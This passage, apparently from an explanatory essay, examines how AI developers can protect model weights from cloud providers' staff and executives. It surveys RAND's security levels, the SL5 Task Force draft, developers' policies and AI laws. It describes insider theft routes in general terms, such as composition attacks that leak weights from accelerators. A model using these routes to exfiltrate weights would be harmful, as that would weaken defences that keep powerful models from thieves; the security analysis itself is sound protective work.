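Government-grade cloud regions have the strongest rules. Amazon's Top Secret region is physically separate from its ordinary cloud and has no connection to the internet. The government sets its security rules and checks compliance. Its operators need security clearances, and even an executive can't lawfully enter without one. Kasten was right that providers know how to run such facilities, but that experience doesn't automatically carry over to their commercial data centres. Government arrangements also vary. The Microsoft system that relied on engineers in China also served the Defense Department, though not for its top-secret work.

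A region without an internet connection can't serve most of Claude's or ChatGPT's customers. Such regions also have much less capacity. In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of additional AI and supercomputing capacity across all its US government regions, some of which are less strict. Its agreement with Anthropic alone covers up to 5 gigawatts. Moving the weights to an isolated region would also give the government more power over the people who guard them, which makes it a poor choice for an owner whose main worry is a state.

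An AI developer that controls its own data centres can serve the public from them while keeping a competitor's executives out. It chooses the locks, receives the camera footage directly and decides who may enter, but building the data centres takes a great deal of money and several years. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres with Fluidstack, and expected them to create about 800 permanent jobs. Some of those workers would have physical access to the servers, and many might work for Fluidstack or its contractors. Fluidstack has less to gain from Claude's weights than Google does, but also less experience protecting them.

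If a developer controlled its own data centres, the building's owner could still plant a device during construction, and a dishonest technician would be just as dangerous. The developer's executives and administrators would also gain power, because no other company would be watching them. For a developer that already has the money and the sites, data centres under its own control look like the best long-term answer to theft by a rival's executives. Until they are ready, posting its own guards at the largest rented sites would help sooner and cost far less.

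The table compares the controls against each kind of provider insider. "Prevents" means the control makes theft much harder, not impossible. A state that recruits one employee faces the same controls as that employee, so the last column covers only a provider that a state has compelled to cooperate.

| Control | Lone technician | Administrator | Colluding group | Executives | Compelled provider |
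|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage, with keys held by the provider | Prevents, unless he works inside it | Fails | Fails if a member works inside it | Fails | Fails |
| Two-person rule with random pairs | Prevents | Prevents, if it covers commands | Prevents, unless a member sets the rota | Fails | Fails |
| Searches for storage devices | Reveals | Fails | Reveals, unless a guard takes part | Fails | Fails |
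| Provider's own logs and cameras | Reveals | Reveals | Fails if the reviewer takes part | Fails | Fails |
| Logs and cameras sent straight to the owner | Reveals | Reveals | Reveals | Fails, unless the owner can test them | Fails, unless the owner can test them |
| Egress limit | Fails | Reveals, if others run the network | Fails if a member can carry out a drive | Fails | Fails |
| Contract and liability | Fails | Fails | Fails | Deters | Fails |
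| Confidential computing | Prevents | Prevents, except on some older chips | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Owner's guards on site | Prevents | Fails | Prevents physical access only | Reveals | Reveals |
| Owner-controlled data centre | Fails, because new technicians replace him | Prevents, if the owner runs the software | Prevents, if all its members work for the old provider | Prevents | Fails if the state can compel the owner too |

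## What security standards, company policies and laws require

A developer can look to published standards, other developers' policies and a few laws to decide how much of this protection it needs. Nearly all of them put the duties on the developer. Only the most demanding would protect the weights from the company that hosts them, and the main AI laws don't require this.

### RAND's levels and the cloud provider

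At its lower security levels, RAND treats the cloud provider as part of the defence. SL2 requires guarded data centres that admit only authorised people, and RAND says a developer can meet this requirement by using a standard cloud provider. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2 but warns that they are one of the biggest risks at that level.

At SL3, which covers insiders and industrial spies, the weights must move from an ordinary cloud to a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". The developer can't share machines with other organisations. It must guard the data centre itself or hire a high-end security firm, instead of leaving this to the building's owner. SL3 also requires a sweep of the premises for intruders about once an hour and a search for unauthorised devices about once a month.

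These rules restrict the provider's technicians, and the rule about guards also takes some power away from its executives. RAND also expects any supplier whose employees could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer, so the developer has grounds to demand strict vetting at the provider.

Another of RAND's SL3 rules, that no third-party service may have access to the weights, is harder to apply because the provider's hypervisor can read them on a standard rented server. Taken strictly, the rule would forbid most of the cloud hosting that RAND allows at SL3. RAND probably means that the developer must not give a third party permission to use the weights. If so, the rule has the same weakness as the wording Habryka and Karnofsky argued over, because anyone able to copy the weights can steal them without permission.

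RAND suspects that no standard cloud service can meet SL4, though a custom one might. The developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and neither one person nor two together can get to it without further approval. RAND also requires confidential computing at this level, with three conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attack. RAND noted in 2024 that the GPU versions did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
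- The TEE must run only signed code that auditors have checked, and that code may output nothing except the model's answers.

A TEE that met all three conditions would protect the weights from the provider's executives as well as its staff, because nobody at the company could hand over the key. The hardware on sale in 2026 still doesn't protect well enough against physical attacks. The condition about keys also makes more work for an owner running many copies of a model. If each TEE makes its own key, the owner can't store one encrypted file for all its servers, and would have to encrypt the weights 1,375 times in the earlier example.

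SL4 also includes a hardware limit on outgoing data. RAND suggests that no more than about 5% of the size of the weights should leave a protected setup in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or about 400 tokens of text per second. Each group of accelerators in the earlier example produces about 730 tokens per second, so even if the limit applied to each group separately, the owner would have to cut each group's output almost by half. If the owner treated the whole site as one setup, its output of a million tokens per second would be about 2,500 times the limit. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them very useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

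RAND's SL5 calls for keeping a production model's weights inside a new kind of sealed device that can run or fine-tune the model but can't output its weights. Armed guards would protect the area, and nobody would work on the system alone. RAND knows of no existing device like this and says SL5 is not currently achievable. Its specification requires a casing that meets Level 6 of FIPS 140-3, apparently by mistake, because that US government standard has only four levels. RAND also advises developers to consult national security agencies about the casing, because even a certified one might not be enough.

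RAND's list of attacks includes theft approved by an organisation's own leaders, in which executives accept payment, often secretly, for access to sensitive material. RAND's example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used to monitor internet traffic with court authorisation. RAND describes this type of attack as one on the AI developer, but it applies equally to a bribed or compelled cloud provider. One of RAND's SL4 measures would help by ensuring that employees know whom to tell about suspicious access, including someone outside the organisation, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved.

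### RAND's 2026 framework for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching SL3. They address 31 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months.

RAND adapted these controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Standards based on this catalogue apply to a supplier mainly through its customer, which writes security requirements into the purchase contract, assesses the supplier, and has the supplier impose the same requirements on its subcontractors. Amazon would therefore have to follow only the controls it had agreed to in a contract. For example, if Amazon refused to let Anthropic choose the guards, Anthropic might miss a target, but Amazon wouldn't have broken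 any rule.

The US government is also working on security standards for data centres. In July 2026, NIST published a draft analysis of security threats and gaps in AI data centres, with basic recommendations, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop includes talks on RAND's SL3 standard, an SL5 standard and a framework from CAISI, the government's AI standards centre. An AWS employee co-chairs one of the sessions. It makes sense to involve cloud companies because they know the most about running data centres, but they also have a reason to prefer standards that treat the host as trustworthy.

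Existing standards don't fully protect against attacks by states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that, outside classified sites, these standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the stray electrical and radio signals that a spy can pick up from equipment. The paper suggests starting from NIST's strictest general controls and adding the controls that AI accelerators need.

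### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The most detailed proposal for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the proposal. It covers what developers have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It is meant to protect against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them.

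Under the draft, all the hardware sits in "Red Zones", which follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, usually without windows, and every entrance is a mantrap. Shielded racks around the machines that hold the weights cut radio signals to about one ten-billionth of their power.

Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort with that clearance, and the site logs everything they do. These rules would stop almost any technician acting alone. As with guards, how well the rules work against the provider's executives depends on who employs the escorts.

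The developer would have to vet applicants itself, using a long questionnaire modelled on the government's and, for the two highest levels, interviews with the applicants and their referees. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough, and they list whether the government would have to help as an open question.

The draft guards against the provider as a company mainly through protections built into the chips. An accelerator would deny the host access to its memory whatever software the host runs, encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators, and resist tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't yet do this, because they rely on the host processor's TEE to isolate their memory and check their code. Researchers have repeatedly broken those TEEs.

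The accelerator would also have to prevent what the draft calls composition attacks, which combine permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, one approved program might copy a block of numbers into working memory, and another might send the contents of working memory out as results. Each is harmless alone, but together they could leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest limiting the chip to a few larger programs that engineers have checked separately and in combination. Chip makers need years to add security features, so developers have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

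This draft covers both the provider's staff and its management, but it can't protect a public chatbot because the SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a developer close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a developer might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

The contributors acknowledged in the draft include Jason Clinton of Anthropic and the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack, which is building data centres with Anthropic. These contributors and their employers don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

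### What the developers promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once made stronger security a condition for building more capable models. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3, released in February 2026, changed this. Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But RAND's SL4, which the old policy called the ASL-4 security standard, is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

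Anthropic's reason is that a developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and think an honest policy is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also point out that the old commitments were never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was about to reach the same capabilities. Version 3 adds a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable.

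The change is a loss for a developer worried about its cloud provider. The standard that Anthropic moved into its recommendations is the lowest at which RAND requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) that could keep out the provider's executives. Anthropic's remaining commitment is ASL-3, and it is disputed whether a provider's employees are in scope under that standard.

According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers. Anthropic said it was investing in stronger protections but didn't believe any leading developer had yet reached the necessary level. It defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems, so they could include a technician or administrator at Amazon.

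OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two security standards, High and Critical, based on what a model can do. Its security controls include limits on access, several layers of defence, checks on suppliers and independent audits. OpenAI's 2024 proposals deal more directly with a cloud provider's technicians.

As of 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, SL3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents these levels as recommendations for the whole field. Google mostly runs Gemini in its own data centres, so it has less need to protect the weights from an outside cloud provider.

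### The Financial Times report

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Gupta quotes her. Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights.

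The claim is plausible because RAND's 2024 description of SL3 rules out ordinary cloud regions and guards who work for the building's owner, and both are hard to avoid when serving millions of people from the large commercial clouds. However, RAND never meant its levels to be a pass-or-fail test, and a developer could get equivalent protection by other means. The coverage also doesn't specify which version of SL3 the assessments used or which requirements the companies missed.

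A single missing requirement can matter a great deal because, as RAND warns, strong defences against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defences against another. A developer with excellent protection against hackers could still lose its weights to a technician with a probe.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on voluntary policies like Anthropic's. Like those policies, the laws focus on the developer.

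The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act calls the developer the "provider", which is easily confused with a cloud provider. The developer has this duty even if another company owns the building, so it has to get the host's cooperation by contract.

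Developers that choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They also agree to restrict physical access to data centres, inspect them for unauthorised people and devices, and use confidential computing where appropriate. An earlier draft set RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) as the minimum, but the final version lets each developer choose its own security goal.

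Signatories must also run background checks on employees and contractors who have or "might reasonably obtain" access to the weights. This wording fits the danger better than a rule covering only people with permission to handle the weights. It probably covers a technician who opens the servers, if the host's employees count as contractors. The checks don't help against the host's executives, since they won't reveal a plan that the company itself has approved.

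California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties". This wording covers cloud providers whether or not they count as insiders. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Developers must follow the framework they publish, but they can leave out any commitments about their cloud provider.

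SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an Amazon employee sold a copy of Claude's weights, Anthropic might not have to report it under this rule until someone was injured or killed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to follow much the same approach.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model. The requirement was meant to make operators watch their customers, not to protect those customers from the operators. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

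The EU's NIS2 Directive requires cloud and data-centre companies to manage the risks to their systems, including through staff security and access controls. These measures should make theft by a technician somewhat less likely, but they offer little protection against the company's management, which is responsible for carrying them out. Trade-secret law also applies to cloud companies, but it mostly punishes theft after it has happened.

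| Standard, policy or law | Does it cover the provider's staff? | Does it cover the provider as a company? | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND SL2 | No | No | Nobody; it is advice |
| RAND SL3 (2024) | Yes | Partly, by taking the guarding out of its hands | Nobody; it is advice |
| RAND SL4 and SL5 | Yes | Yes, if the TEE resists physical attack | Nobody; it is advice |
| SL5 Task Force draft | Yes | Yes, if chip makers build suitable accelerators | Nobody; it is a proposal |
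| Anthropic's ASL-3 | Disputed | Disputed | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Only if the developer includes it in its goal | Developers that sign |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer decides | The developer decides | Large developers |
| NIS2 | Yes, in general terms | No | Cloud and data-centre companies |

### How much security is worth the cost

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most about measures that would slow research.

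Holden Karnofsky thinks that at some levels of capability it is enough to stop opportunistic thieves. The case for this is strongest when the main danger is that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. A government that can break into a well-defended data centre probably has weapons experts already, so the stolen model would help it less. But the government might lose control of its copy, and the weights could then reach amateurs. Karnofsky also argues that SL5 isn't currently possible, so a developer that promised it couldn't keep the promise.

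The case for protection against states is strongest when a model can do AI research. A state that stole such a model could use it to build better ones, and the theft could change which country leads in AI. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want preparations to start now, since a developer can't add a shielded building or a new chip design at short notice. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen thinks developers would also need classified threat assessments and specialised help from the government.

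Stronger security would slow researchers down. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because all code there would have to be tested and signed first. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, since large data transfers between sites would have to be made on encrypted drives. Even at SL4, RAND would require changes to the software that handles the weights to wait at least 24 hours for review.

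Whether tighter security is worthwhile depends on the risk of theft and the size of the developer's lead. If it slows research by 20%, a year of work falls about 2.4 months short. If the developer is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out its whole lead, the security breaks even when it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 40 percentage points, for example from 50% to 10%. A developer that thinks the chance is only 5% would lose more time than it saved. But this calculation counts only the developer's competitive position. The public would bear most of the harm if someone used a stolen model to make a weapon, so a developer looking only at its own interests would probably choose too little security.

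Protecting the weights from a cloud provider slows research less than most of SL5 does. SL5's strictest rules slow research because they isolate the developer's own staff from the weights. Guards at a rented site and confidential computing for inference mainly affect the machines that serve the model to customers. A developer that rejects SL5 because it would slow research too much can therefore still protect the weights from its cloud provider.
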